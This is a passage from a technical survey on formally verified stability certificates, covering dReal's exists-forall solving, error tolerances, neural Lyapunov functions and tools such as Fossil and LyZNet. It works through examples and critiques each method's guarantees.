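The parameters p may be the gains of a controller or the coefficients of a Lyapunov function, and c is the condition that must hold at every state x. Global optimisation has the same form, because a function f has its minimum at p if f(p) ≤ f(x) for all x. *Delta-Decidability over the Reals* proves that a δ-decision procedure exists for such sentences. In 2018, Kong and colleagues built a practical one into dReal.

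### A gain for a one-variable system

Consider the system ẋ = x/2 − k·tanh(x), where k is a gain between 0 and 2. Without control (k = 0), x grows. The task is to find a k for which V = x² falls at a rate of at least 0.1 for every x in [0.5, 2]. The rate of change of V is 2xẋ = x² − 2k·x·tanh(x), so the condition is

f(k, x) = 2k·x·tanh(x) − x² − 0.1 ≥ 0 for all x in [0.5, 2]

A gain that satisfies it also works on [−2, −0.5], because tanh is an odd function.

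Plain branch-and-prune treats k and x alike, as values to find. For f(k, x) ≥ 0 it might return k = 1 and x = 1, where f is 0.42. But k = 1 fails at x = 2, where V grows at a rate of 0.14. Searching for f(k, x) < 0 does not help, because a violation at k = 0 does not show whether k = 2 works. Fixing k = 2 and evaluating f over the whole range of x at once with interval arithmetic gives [−3.2, 7.4], which includes negative values, although the true values lie between 0.57 and 3.62.

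### Shrinking the box of gains

Kong and colleagues turn the "for all" condition into a contractor for the parameters. Given a box of gains, dReal searches for a pair (k, x) that violates the condition, with k in the box. It keeps the x it finds, here called b, and forgets the k. Since a good gain has to work at b too, f(k, b) ≥ 0 is an ordinary constraint on k alone, and the usual contractors can shrink the box with it. Then the search starts again on the smaller box. One possible run goes like this:

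| round | violation found | constraint on k | remaining gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k = 0, x = 1 | 1.523k ≥ 1.1 | [0.722, 2] |
| 2 | k = 0.75, x = 1.5 | 2.715k ≥ 2.35 | [0.865, 2] |
| 3 | k = 0.9, x = 2 | 3.856k ≥ 4.1 | [1.063, 2] |
| 4 | none | | [1.063, 2] |

If the range of gains had been [0, 1], the constraint at x = 2 would have emptied the box, and dReal would have returned unsat, proving that no gain between 0 and 1 is enough.

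When a condition contains "or", dReal prunes the box once for each alternative and keeps the smallest box that encloses all the results, so even a good counterexample may not shrink the box. If the constraint at b were "k ≤ 0.2 or k ≥ 1.8", the enclosing box would still be [0, 2], and dReal would have to split it.

The method resembles the counterexample-guided loop, which tests one candidate at a time. *Counter-Example Guided Synthesis of Control Lyapunov Functions for Switched Systems* (2015) explains that each counterexample rules out the failed candidate and all others that fail at the same point. The loop must end if there are finitely many candidates, but over the real numbers it can keep proposing slightly different values forever. Kong and colleagues shrink and split boxes without ever picking a candidate, so the search makes progress even when a counterexample rules out very little.

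### What a spurious counterexample does

The inner search for a violation is itself a call to dReal, so it can return a spurious point b. Pruning at b still never removes a good gain, because a good gain satisfies f(k, b) ≥ 0 at every b in the range, whether or not b is a real violation. A spurious point therefore cannot cause a false unsat.

The danger is a false δ-sat. Suppose δ = 0.05 and the outer search has narrowed the gains to [0.90, 0.91]. None of these gains works, since f(0.9, 2) = −0.63. But an inner search for f < 0 with a tolerance of 0.05 may return any point where f is at most 0.05, such as k = 0.9 and x = 1.55, where f is 0.047. At x = 1.55 the constraint requires only k ≥ 0.883, so the box does not shrink. The loop stops, and because the small box has survived pruning, dReal reports δ-sat with a gain of about 0.9. With that gain, V grows at a rate of 0.53 at x = 2, far outside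 the tolerance.

The remedy, which Kong and colleagues call double-sided error control, is to require a violation of at least ε. The inner query becomes f(k, x) ≤ −ε instead of f(k, x) < 0, and dReal solves it with a separate tolerance δ′.

- If the inner search returns a point, f is at most −ε + δ′ there. The violation is real if this number is negative, so δ′ has to be smaller than ε.
- If the inner search returns unsat, f is above −ε for every gain in the box and every x. The final answer promises f ≥ −δ, so ε has to be smaller than δ.

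Together these give

0 < δ′ < ε < δ

With δ = 0.05, one could choose ε = 0.04 and δ′ = 0.02. The inner search can then no longer return the point at x = 1.55, because f is positive there. Every point it returns has f ≤ −0.02. Since f changes by at most 3.9 per unit of k, the gain at such a point is at least 0.005 too small, and pruning removes that gain and all smaller ones. Two rounds are enough to empty the box [0.90, 0.91], and one is enough if the search returns x = 2.

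Kong and colleagues then prove that the whole procedure is δ-complete by checking the conditions on pruning operators. Boxes never grow, and no solution is lost, for the reason given above. It remains to show that a small surviving box nearly satisfies the condition. If w is the width of the box, an ordinary contractor for f(k, b) ≥ 0 leaves only gains with f(k, b) ≥ −c·w, for some constant c. A true violation has f ≤ −(ε − δ′). Once c·w is smaller than ε − δ′, the violating gain cannot survive, so the box has to shrink until no violation is left. (The printed pseudocode ends the loop as soon as the box changes, which must be a misprint for the opposite.)

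In their experiments, Kong and colleagues set ε = 0.99δ and δ′ = 0.98δ. This leaves a gap of only δ/100, so if the contractors are weak, the boxes may have to become very small before the solver can use a violation to remove them.

### Better counterexamples through local optimisation

The run in the table above needed three counterexamples because the first two violated the condition only slightly. A counterexample at x = 2 would have cut the box to [1.063, 2] immediately. To find stronger counterexamples, Kong and colleagues pass each one to NLopt, which searches nearby for a point that violates the condition more. When k = 0, f = −x² − 0.1, so NLopt would start from x = 1 and move x up to 2, the end of its range.

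A local optimiser may get stuck in a poor local minimum, but this cannot make the result wrong, since dReal may prune at any state in the range. A poor minimum only wastes time, so Kong and colleagues stop NLopt after a millisecond or 100 evaluations. dReal 4 offers the technique as the option `--local-optimization`, with a default limit of 10 milliseconds.

### Global optimisation

Kong and colleagues tested the method on 24 standard optimisation problems, most with two variables, at δ = 0.0001. The functions are difficult for ordinary descent methods. Ripple 1, for example, has 252,004 local minima on the unit square, and dReal found the global one in about 6 milliseconds. The table lists some of the times.

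| problem | without local optimisation (s) | with local optimisation (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Ackley, 2 variables | 0.058 | 0.005 |
| Ackley, 4 variables | 8.226 | 0.193 |
| Booth | 0.504 | 0.002 |
| Holder Table 2 | 52.9 | 41.7 |
| Aluffi-Pentini | 0.032 | 0.187 |

dReal solved 21 of the 24 problems faster with local optimisation, though the paper's text gives 20 of 23. The only baseline is dReal without local optimisation, so the results do not show how the method compares with dedicated global optimisers. On the Ackley function, going from two variables to four made the search about 140 times slower without local optimisation and about 40 times slower with it.

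The reported minima mostly agree with the known ones to within δ. One exception is the Simionescu function, where dReal found −0.0720 and the table's reference value is −0.0726. The exact minimum is −0.072, so dReal is right. Another is the Eggholder function, where dReal's value is too high by about 0.0004, or four times δ. The minimum lies on the edge of the domain, where the function falls by about 3.4 per unit. If the domain is a constraint in the query, δ loosens the edge too, and a shift of 0.0001 there changes the value by 0.00034, which would explain most of the gap.

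### Lyapunov functions from a single query

Kong and colleagues also searched for Lyapunov functions of the form c₁x₁² + c₂x₂² + c₃x₁x₂. For a damped pendulum, ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = −sin(x₁) − x₂, dReal found this function in 44 seconds:

V = 35.69x₁² + 84.39x₂² + 40.68x₁x₂

Kong and colleagues compared their method with that of James Kapinski and colleagues, who solved the same problem in 2014 with simulations and linear programs. The 2014 method took 74 seconds to find a candidate and another 8 to verify it with Mathematica. The computers were probably different, so the times show only that the two methods' speeds are in the same range.

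When dReal checks a given V, the useful answer is unsat, which does not depend on δ. In an exists-forall query, the useful answer is δ-sat, which guarantees only that the conditions hold when weakened by δ. The pendulum query leaves room for this weakening by requiring 50V > 0.5 and a rate of change of 50V below −0.5. At δ = 0.05, the weakened conditions still guarantee bounds of 0.45 and −0.45, which is enough for a Lyapunov function.

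However, δ also loosens the condition that defines the region. The query requires every state either to lie outside the ring 0.01 < x₁² + x₂² < 1 or to satisfy the Lyapunov conditions. After weakening, a state counts as outside if x₁² + x₂² is at most 0.06 or at least 0.95. The δ-sat answer therefore guarantees the conditions only at distances between about 0.245 and 0.975 from the equilibrium, instead of between 0.1 and 1. Here a direct calculation covers the remaining states by showing that V decreases everywhere in the unit disc except at the equilibrium.

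The other example, the damped Mathieu system, is more problematic. Its equations are ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = −x₂ − (2 + sin t)x₁, so its stiffness varies with time. dReal took 27 seconds to find

V = 90.28x₁² + 50.54x₂² + 54.70x₁x₂

This query requires only that V be positive and its rate of change negative, with no margin, so at δ = 0.05 dReal could also answer δ-sat for a V that slowly increases. The V that dReal returned does decrease throughout the queried range, but that range covers only times t between 0.1 and 1. V increases at some states whenever sin t exceeds 0.96, which is about 9% of each period. At t = π/2 and the state (0.45, −0.88), for example, it increases at a rate of about 1.1. V is therefore not a Lyapunov function for the system over all time.

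*Artifact evaluation* (Kong, 2018) provides the programs for all these experiments and a virtual machine to run them. A user who wants an exact result can fix the coefficients that dReal returns and run an ordinary query for a violation. If the answer is unsat, those coefficients satisfy the condition exactly, without the δ tolerance.

### The counterexample loop as an alternative

*A Counter-Example Guided Framework for Robust Synthesis of Switched Systems* (Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan, 2015) had already used dReal in a plain counterexample loop. Its controllers switch a machine between a few modes, and the certificate shows that at every state some mode makes progress. The exact solver Z3 finds candidate coefficients for the certificate, and dReal searches for a state where they fail. As in the car example, a spurious counterexample can delay the loop but cannot produce a false certificate.

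They compared dReal with a relaxation based on linear matrix inequalities (LMIs), a type of convex problem. The relaxation works only for polynomial systems and can miss certificates that exist. Each problem had a one-hour time limit.

| state variables | modes | dReal (s) | dReal with disturbances (s) | LMI (s) | LMI with disturbances (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 2.2 | 14.5 | 0.5 | 7.7 |
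| 4 | 5 | 14.9 | timeout | 1.5 | 64.6 |
| 5 | 6 | 596.5 | timeout | 3.7 | 484.8 |
| 6 | 4 | 2,995.6 | timeout | 9.2 | 679.0 |
| 9 | 4 | timeout | timeout | 202.3 | failed |

The quadratic certificate for six states has 21 coefficients, seven times as many as in the pendulum query. Finding them is comparatively easy, because the conditions are linear in the coefficients when the state is fixed. As the number of states grows, the search for a violating state becomes the bottleneck.

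The loop also had trouble with barrier certificates, whose main condition applies only where the barrier function C is zero. After each counterexample, Z3 could change the coefficients slightly so that C was no longer zero at that point, and the loop ran until it reached its iteration limit. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan replaced the condition with one that applies everywhere outside the initial set but weakens as C gets further from zero, at a rate set by a number λ. On a two-variable system, the loop found no certificate for λ up to 0.4, succeeded in 31 seconds at λ = 1 and in 540 seconds at λ = 5, and timed out after 15 minutes at λ = 10.

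### Why networks are usually trained instead

If the unknown V is a neural network, its weights and biases become the "exists" variables. Even a tiny network with two inputs, six tanh neurons and one output has 25 of them. Halving each variable's range once gives 2²⁵, or about 34 million, boxes. More fundamentally, the weights sit inside tanh, so a counterexample no longer gives a linear constraint on them, and the contractors remove less of each box.

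Symmetry makes this worse. Swapping two hidden neurons does not change the network's output, and neither does flipping the signs of a tanh neuron's bias and all its weights. Six neurons give 720 · 64 = 46,080 equivalent versions of every solution, spread across the parameter box. A contractor has to keep all of them, so it can hardly shrink the box before dReal has split it many times.

Gradient training needs only one of these versions and easily handles thousands of weights. The solver still has to check the result, but that problem is easier, one level lower in the polynomial hierarchy, and its variables include the states but not the weights. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2020) therefore trains its networks by gradient descent and uses dReal only to search for violations.

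Other methods can also supply the candidate. *Automated and Sound Synthesis of Lyapunov Functions with SMT Solvers* (2020) reports that a loop built on Z3 scales to models with at least ten dimensions, and *LLM2Cert* (2026) uses a language model to propose the certificate and an SMT solver or the proof assistant Lean to check it. If any of these methods fails to find a certificate, however, one may still exist. An unsat answer to an exists-forall query rules out every parameter value in the given range, so the query remains useful for small controllers with a few gains.

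## Case 4: Neural Lyapunov Control

In *Neural Lyapunov Control*, Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao use the counterexample-guided loop to train a controller and a Lyapunov function V together. They claim that the controlled system is provably stable once dReal finds no more violations. But the query excludes a ball around the equilibrium and doesn't check some properties that a stability proof needs.

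### Training the controller and V together

The simplest test system is an inverted pendulum, a 150-gram weight on a half-metre rod that a motor has to keep upright. Its state x consists of the angle θ from upright and the angular velocity θ̇. The motor applies a torque u:

θ̈ = (mgℓ sin θ + u − 0.1θ̇) / (mℓ²)

The controller is linear, with one weight per state variable. Training starts from the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard method that computes the best linear controller for a linear approximation of the system near the equilibrium. Starting from random weights made good controllers hard to learn. For the pendulum, training ended with u = −23.17θ − 6.80θ̇.

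V is a small network with one hidden layer, which has six neurons in the pendulum's case:

V(x) = tanh(W₂ tanh(W₁x + b₁) + b₂)

ReLU neurons are unsuitable because the Lyapunov conditions involve the derivative of V, and a ReLU network has none at its kinks.

The learner minimises a loss function called the Lyapunov risk over N sample states x₁, …, x_N:

(1/N) Σᵢ [max(0, −V(xᵢ)) + max(0, ∇V(xᵢ) · f(xᵢ))] + V(0)²

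A sample adds to the loss only if V is negative or rising there. Suppose there are two samples. At one, V is 0.3 and rises at a rate of 0.2. At the other, V is −0.1 and falls. If V(0) = 0.2, the loss is (0.2 + 0.1)/2 + 0.04 = 0.19. Every Lyapunov function has a loss of zero, but so does the useless function V = 0, so a low loss does not prove that V is a Lyapunov function.

An optional extra loss term, the average of ‖x‖ − αV(x) over the samples, is meant to enlarge the region of attraction by making V grow evenly with distance from the origin. As printed, it cannot do that, because ‖x‖ does not depend on the weights and the term only pushes V up everywhere. Squaring the difference would fit the stated purpose.

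### The query and the loop

After each round of training, dReal searches the domain D for a state x that satisfies

Σᵢ xᵢ² ≥ ε and (V(x) ≤ 0 or ∇V(x) · f(x) ≥ 0)

The first condition leaves out a ball around the origin, where V falls arbitrarily slowly and dReal could always return a spurious point. The ball has radius √ε because ε bounds the sum of squares. For example, ε = 0.25 removes a ball of radius 0.5.

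When dReal returns δ-sat, the algorithm adds the returned state to the samples without labeling it as a failure of V. The learner computes the loss at that state, so a spurious counterexample cannot introduce false information into training.

Spurious counterexamples can still stall the loop, as in the car example. At a spurious point, V is already positive and falling, so both max terms are zero and the new sample does not change the weights. Adding a margin to the loss helps. With max(0, ∇V · f + 0.01), for example, the learner keeps adjusting V until it falls at a rate of at least 0.01 at that point.

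### Four systems

Chang and colleagues used ε = 0.25 and δ = 0.01 during training, then rechecked each result with a smaller ε. The path-following system is a wheeled vehicle that follows a circle, the ducted fan models a hovering aircraft, and the two-link robot balances like two stacked pendulums.

| system | state variables | training time (s) | dReal time (s) | iterations | final ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
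| inverted pendulum | 2 | 25.5 | 0.6 | 430 | 0.04 |
| path following | 2 | 36.3 | 0.2 | 610 | 0.01 |
| ducted fan | 6 | 1,455 | 50.8 | 3,000 | 0.01 |
| two-link robot | 4 | 6,000 | 458 | 4,000 | 0.01 |

dReal took at most 7% of the total time. The two-link robot needed nine times as much solver time as the ducted fan although it has fewer variables. One likely reason is that its accelerations come from inverting a matrix that depends on the angles, which makes the formula longer.

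Chang and colleagues report regions of attraction 300% to 600% larger than LQR's. For the pendulum, they also compare against sum-of-squares (SOS) methods, which look for a polynomial V that is a sum of squares. The neural network V satisfies the Lyapunov conditions on a disc of radius 6. The SOS region is an ellipse with diameters of 1.75 and 1.2, and the LQR ellipse measures 6 by 0.1.

This comparison is between a disc on which the conditions hold and ellipses that are regions of attraction. Oddly, many simulated trajectories escape from the pendulum's SOS region, even though the pendulum is the only system whose SOS function passed dReal's full check. If a function passes the check, trajectories cannot leave its level sets inside the checked domain, so either the region is not such a level set or the simulations used a different controller.

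### What the ball leaves out

The pendulum's final ball includes a tilt of 0.2 radians, or 11 degrees, and the ball for path following includes states where the vehicle is off course by a tenth of the circle's radius. Chang and colleagues nevertheless describe states inside the ball as physically insignificant disturbances.

Readers can compute V(0) for each network, and some of the other numbers below, from the weights in the appendix of *Neural Lyapunov Control*.

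| system | radius of domain | ball during training | final ball | V(0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inverted pendulum | 6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| path following | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.27 |
| ducted fan | not given | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.007 |
| two-link robot | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.70 |

For the two-link robot, the ball used in training was as large as the domain. Taken literally, the training query could find violations only on the surface of the domain, and the final check with ε = 0.01 was the first to test points inside it. For path following, the training ball covered 39% of the domain.

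V(0) should be 0, but the query does not check this, and the loss only discourages other values. A positive V(0) weakens the test V(x) > 0, because adding a large enough constant to any bounded function makes it positive everywhere. Subtracting V(0) afterwards would make the value at the origin 0, but the condition to prove would then be V(x) > V(0), which the solver did not prove.

An unsat result for the condition that V falls still rules out a minimum of V between the ball and the edge of the domain, because V cannot fall at a state where its gradient is zero. However, a minimum inside the ball need not be at the origin. For the pendulum, the printed V has a slope of about 0.007 at the origin, and its minimum is near θ = −0.01, θ̇ = 0.02. If the slope at the origin is not exactly zero, V rises along trajectories through some states arbitrarily close to the origin. The printed V is therefore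 not a Lyapunov function on the whole disc, even after subtracting V(0).

The unsat answer proves that V falls at some minimum positive rate outside the ball, so a trajectory that stays in the domain must reach the ball in finite time. The trajectory can leave the ball again. If the pendulum starts at rest at 0.19 radians, which is inside the ball, the controller pulls it back so hard that its speed reaches nearly 0.6 radians per second, three times the ball's radius. Later excursions are limited because V is at most about 0.226 on the ball and falls outside it, but the set where V is below 0.226 includes speeds of up to about 1.8 radians per second.

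The pendulum does settle at the upright position. Its linear approximation there has eigenvalues −3.3 and −181, both negative, which proves local stability. Chang and colleagues did not include this step, but later tools such as LyZNet use it to complete the proof.

### The level set

*Neural Lyapunov Control* correctly takes a level set {x : V(x) ≤ β} inside the domain as the region of attraction. But the query does not contain β, and the paper does not explain how Chang and colleagues chose or checked its value. A second query, for a state on the edge of the domain with V(x) ≤ β, would show whether the value is valid.

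For the pendulum, the printed V drops to about 0.32 on the circle of radius 6, so β has to be smaller than that. The resulting proven region is long and thin, including speeds of nearly 6 radians per second but tilts of only about 0.6 radians. Its area is roughly 9, about a twelfth of the 113 covered by the disc on which V is valid.

Wu, Kantaros and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, reran the method and measured the level sets on a fine grid. On the pendulum, the average area over ten runs was 11, which fits the estimate above, compared with 14 for LQR and 6 for SOS. LQR had the largest area even though Wu and colleagues limited its torque to 6 newton-metres and left the learned controller unlimited. At the edge of the disc, the printed controller can output 145 newton-metres, about 200 times the largest torque that gravity exerts on this pendulum.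 When the learned controller was also limited to 6 newton-metres, only 20% of the runs succeeded.

On their version of path following, the learned controller's average area was 0.5 on a domain of radius 1 and 1.4 on a domain of radius 1.5, compared with 1.02 for LQR and 1.8 for SOS. These results do not refute the claimed 300% to 600% advantage, because the domains and some constants differ from those of the original experiments, but they show that the advantage depends heavily on the setup.

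### The relaxation and the role of δ

For the ducted fan and the two-link robot, Chang and colleagues "numerically relaxed the conditions slightly" so that dReal would not run into numerical problems. They do not say which conditions they relaxed or by how much. For details, they refer to the *Neural Lyapunov Control* website, whose main page has only the abstract, links and example results.

The two results would no longer prove stability if the requirement that V decrease were relaxed. Consider the unstable system ẋ = 0.001x with V = x² on [−1, 1]. V increases at a rate of at most 0.002, so it passes a test that allows any rate below 0.01, but every trajectory except x = 0 moves away from the origin. Even with a small relaxation, proving stability therefore requires an additional argument.

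dReal had trouble with the ducted fan because its V is extremely flat. At the hover point V is 0.0075, and a metre to the side it is 0.0076. At δ = 0.01, the weakened condition V(x) ≤ 0.01 holds at both points, so dReal may return the second as a counterexample even if V is valid. Multiplying V by 1,000 before the query would have avoided this particular problem, as it would for the car's barrier function.

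The two-link robot has a different problem, because the appendix gives its result for δ = 0.01, the same as the final ε. Weakening then turns Σxᵢ² ≥ 0.01 into Σxᵢ² ≥ 0, so the query includes the origin again. The rate of change of V is zero there, so the origin satisfies the weakened formula, and dReal could correctly have returned δ-sat for any V. This choice of δ contradicts the paper's advice to make δ much smaller than ε.

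Chang and colleagues correctly state that the choice of δ does not affect the guarantee, but this is easy to misread. δ influences whether the user gets an unsat answer, and a user who does not get one may be tempted to enlarge ε or relax a condition, which does change what the answer proves. For example, V falls at a rate below 0.005 in places on the edge of the pendulum's final ball, and at δ = 0.01 dReal may report these states as violations. The user can lower δ, which increases solving time, or enlarge the ball, which weakens the theorem.

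Neural Lyapunov Control also states that its values of ε and δ "do not affect the stability guarantees". This is true of the values used in training, because the guarantee depends only on the final check. But the final ε does affect the guarantee, because it defines the region that the proof leaves out.

Repeating the checks from the appendix alone would be difficult. The printed controllers for path following and the ducted fan output zero at the origin, but the printed equations need a constant nonzero input to have an equilibrium there. Without it, the vehicle would drive straight off its circle and the fan would fall. The controller outputs are presumably offsets from that constant input, but this is not stated in the appendix.

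### Exact checks with polynomial networks

Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, do not leave a ball around the origin out of the check. Their networks have no biases and use polynomial activations, in practice x², so V(0) = 0 by construction. They apply the method to polynomial systems, which lets the exact solver Z3 check V at every state in the domain except the origin. Abate and colleagues point out that a check that leaves out a ball proves only practical stability, meaning that trajectories end up near the equilibrium, while their check proves that trajectories converge to it.

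A later paper compared its polynomial-network method with *Neural Lyapunov Control* on four polynomial systems. *Neural Lyapunov Control* succeeded on domains of radius 1 with a ball of radius 0.1 left out, and timed out on larger domains. The polynomial networks reached radii between 100 and 1,000 and were faster on three of the four systems. Unlike *Neural Lyapunov Control*, the polynomial-network method does not design a controller.

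Their guarantee is stronger at the origin, but they too report the domain on which V is valid rather than a level set. One of their examples is

ẋ = −x + xy, ẏ = −y

on a disc of radius 100. For V = ax² + by², the rate of change is 2ax²(y − 1) − 2by². Keeping it negative throughout the disc requires b to be about 2,500 times a. The largest level set inside the disc is then an ellipse that reaches 100 along the x-axis but only 2 along the y-axis, which is 2% of the disc's area.

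The comparison with the other methods also covered only states with nonnegative coordinates. In one of the systems, ż = −z − 1.5y, so a trajectory starting at z = 0 with y > 0 immediately leaves the checked set. A certificate on that set alone does not prove that system stable.

### Fossil

Fossil is a tool for finding certificates. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) describes the method behind its second version. The method trains networks as certificates, with controllers if needed, and checks the conditions with Z3 if everything is polynomial and with dReal otherwise. The tool's own paper, *Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023), adds cvc5 as a third solver.

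Fossil distinguishes a Lyapunov function, which proves that some region of attraction exists, from a region-of-attraction certificate, which proves that a set chosen by the user lies inside one. To construct the certificate, Fossil uses samples to estimate the smallest level set that contains the user's set. The solver then proves that this level set contains the user's set and that the Lyapunov conditions hold on the whole level set. A sampling error can make this proof fail but cannot produce a false certificate.

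Fossil still removes a very small region around the origin when dReal does the checking, but not when Z3 does. Fossil gets more out of each counterexample by adding random points around it and following the gradient to states where the violation is worse. It rounds the network's coefficients before the check, so the proof applies to the rounded function.

Edwards and colleagues ran each benchmark ten times with different random starting weights. Most succeeded in 90% to 100% of runs and took less than a minute on average. The lowest success rate was 50%, for a region of attraction around two separate starting sets. The benchmarks have at most eight state variables, and Edwards and colleagues expect the solvers to scale poorly beyond that.

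### Discrete time and a mixed-integer solver

A computer updates a controller's output at intervals, so Wu and colleagues use a discrete-time model with steps of 0.05 seconds. V has to fall by at least some ζ > 0 at each step. Both V and the controller are ReLU networks, which a mixed-integer linear program can represent exactly. The dynamics are not piecewise linear, so they divide the domain into boxes and enclose the dynamics between linear bounds on each one. The solver CPLEX then looks for a violation. If it finds one that does not occur under the true dynamics, the program splits the box and searches again.

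In this setting, a trajectory can jump over the edge of the domain in a single step, so checking V only on the edge is not enough. Wu and colleagues therefore compute how far outside the domain one step can reach, and find the smallest value of V between the edge and that distance. Trajectories inside any level set below this value cannot jump out of the domain.

They still leave out a small cube around the origin, but they prove that if the cube is small enough, every trajectory from the level set reaches it, returns to it infinitely often and stays in a small level set around it. However, CPLEX computes in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so outward rounding does not protect its answers.

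On the pendulum, the method took 8 seconds on average and found regions with an average area of 61. It also worked on a cart with a pole and on a planar drone, where dReal-based training failed. For these two systems, the regions were tiny, with volumes of 0.021 in a box of volume 16 for the cart and 0.011 in a box of volume 64 for the drone.

When Wu and colleagues replaced CPLEX with dReal in their own loop, the pendulum took 6 seconds instead of 8. On path following with a controller from reinforcement learning, no dReal run finished within ten minutes, while CPLEX averaged 14 seconds. With dReal, the cart took more than two hours and the drone more than 24. These tests used ReLU networks, which suit a mixed-integer solver better than dReal, so they provide little evidence about dReal's speed on smooth networks of the same size.

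### Switched systems

Huang, Li and Yin (2026), in *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions*, extend the approach to systems that switch between modes. They train one network v per mode and define its Lyapunov function as V(x) = v(x) − v(0), so V(0) = 0 exactly. dReal checks that each V is positive and decreases in its own mode, and that the new mode's V is lower than the old mode's wherever a switch is possible. They also add a margin to the training loss.

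| work | solver | left out around the equilibrium | checks a level set |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Neural Lyapunov Control* | dReal | ball of radius 0.1 or 0.2 | no |
| Abate and colleagues | Z3 | nothing | no |
| Edwards and colleagues (Fossil) | Z3 or dReal | a very small region, with dReal only | yes, for region-of-attraction certificates |
| Wu and colleagues | CPLEX | cube with sides of 0.2 | yes |
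| Huang and colleagues | dReal | ball of radius 0.15 or 0.5 | no |

Huang and colleagues claim only practical stability, but they define it as entering the ball and remaining there, from any starting state in the domain. Their conditions do not imply this. One of their examples has a mode with the linear equations

ẋ₁ = −0.2x₁ − 2x₂, ẋ₂ = x₁ − 0.2x₂

a domain of radius 6 and a ball of radius 0.5. A trajectory that starts inside the ball at (0, 0.49) and stays in this mode swings out to a distance of about 0.55. If it starts at (0, 6), on the edge of the domain, it reaches a distance of about 6.8, where dReal has checked nothing.

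## Case 5: LyZNet and the region around the equilibrium

Most of the dReal stability proofs in Case 4 leave out a ball around the equilibrium, because V and its rate of change both go to zero there. This is true of every Lyapunov function, so better networks would not remove the need to leave out the ball.

### How far the tolerance reaches

The system ẋ = −x with V = x² is about as easy as stability gets. V falls at a rate of 2x², so the following query for a violation has no solution:

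∃ x ∈ [−1, 1] : x ≠ 0 and (x² ≤ 0 or −2x² ≥ 0)

With δ = 0.001, the condition x ≠ 0 no longer excludes anything, and the other two become x² ≤ 0.001 and 2x² ≤ 0.001. The weakened query therefore has solutions wherever |x| is at most 0.0316, and dReal may return δ-sat with any of them. A different V would change the radius of this region but not eliminate it.

The size of the ball the user must exclude depends on how the query excludes it. If the variable ranges over [0.04, 1], δ does not loosen that range, and dReal must return unsat. If the query instead contains the constraint x² ≥ 0.04², in the style of *Neural Lyapunov Control*, δ loosens this constraint too, and the radius must exceed √0.002, or about 0.045, for the theory to guarantee unsat. dReal may still return unsat for smaller balls.

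Reducing δ from 0.001 to 10⁻⁹ shrinks the radius of the region where the check can fail only a thousandfold, and no positive δ shrinks it to zero. The problem is worse for flatter systems. For ẋ = −x³ with V = x², the check of the decrease condition alone can fail at δ = 0.001 up to a radius of 0.15.

Dividing by x² solves the problem in the first example. V/x² is 1 and the rate of change divided by x² is −2, so both conditions hold by a fixed margin right up to the origin. The user has to cancel x² by algebra, because interval arithmetic cannot divide by a box that contains zero. Most systems do not simplify this easily, and the user has to find a bound from which the factor that vanishes at the origin can be cancelled.

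### A quadratic function near the origin

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *LyZNet*, present a Python tool that finds such a bound automatically. (Jun Liu, the first author, is not the Liu of the heart-cell study.) The tool splits the system into a linear part and a remainder:

ẋ = Ax + g(x)

The matrix A contains the partial derivatives of f at the origin, and g shrinks faster than x does. The method requires every eigenvalue of A to have a negative real part, which makes the equilibrium exponentially stable. For any positive definite matrix Q, the equation PA + AᵀP = −Q then has a unique solution P, and the function V_P(x) = xᵀPx changes along trajectories at the rate

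−xᵀQx + 2xᵀP g(x)

V_P therefore falls wherever 2xᵀP g(x) ≤ r‖x‖², with r slightly below the smallest eigenvalue of Q. Both sides vanish at the origin, so dReal would still return a counterexample there. But g(0) = 0, and the mean value theorem bounds g(x) by its derivative matrix Dg along the line from the origin to x, times ‖x‖. The factor ‖x‖² then appears on both sides and cancels. What remains for dReal is

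2‖P · Dg(x)‖ ≤ r for every x with V_P(x) ≤ c

At the origin Dg is zero, so the left side is 0 and the slack is r. If Q is the identity matrix, r is nearly 1, about a thousand times dReal's default δ. Some positive c always works, and an unsat answer proves convergence from the whole ellipse V_P ≤ c, without excluding a ball around the origin.

The reversed Van der Pol system, a standard test case, makes a good example:

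ẋ₁ = −x₂, ẋ₂ = x₁ − μ(1 − x₁²)x₂

For μ = 1 and Q equal to the identity, a hand calculation gives V_P = 1.5x₁² − x₁x₂ + x₂². The condition becomes |x₁| · √(x₁² + 4x₂²) ≤ 0.447. It holds on the ellipse V_P ≤ 0.298, which extends to |x₁| ≈ 0.49 and |x₂| ≈ 0.60.

For an inverted pendulum with a linear controller, the left side of the condition is 0.488 · (1 − cos x₁). This is at most 0.976, just under 1, for any angle, so the pendulum is stable from every starting state. Liu and colleagues report that LyZNet verified this within a millisecond.

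### Joining the ellipse to the network

The ellipse is usually small because the bound is crude. LyZNet enlarges it in two steps, both of which check only points away from the origin. It first uses dReal to look for a larger level of the same V_P such that V_P falls at a rate of at least ε everywhere between the two levels. In the Van der Pol example, the largest such level is about 2.30, which makes the area nearly eight times as large.

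Then the network W takes over. Let c be the level proved so far and X the domain. dReal checks three conditions for x in X:

- if c₁ ≤ W(x) ≤ c₂, then ∇W(x) · f(x) ≤ −ε
- if W(x) ≤ c₁, then V_P(x) ≤ c
- if x is on the edge of X, then W(x) > c₂

A trajectory that starts where W ≤ c₂ therefore cannot leave X. W falls at a rate of at least ε until it reaches c₁, which takes at most (c₂ − c₁)/ε units of time. The state is then inside the ellipse, where V_P guarantees that it converges to the equilibrium.

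The network does not have to satisfy any Lyapunov condition near the origin. W(0) need not be zero, and the minimum of W may lie slightly off the equilibrium, as it does for the pendulum in *Neural Lyapunov Control*. A spurious counterexample does less harm here than in a training loop. LyZNet finds the levels by bisection, so a spurious counterexample makes the reported region smaller, but every reported region is still verified by an unsat answer.

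### Training toward the largest region

LyZNet trains W to solve Zubov's equation, which Vladimir Zubov introduced to describe the exact set of states that converge to the equilibrium, the domain of attraction:

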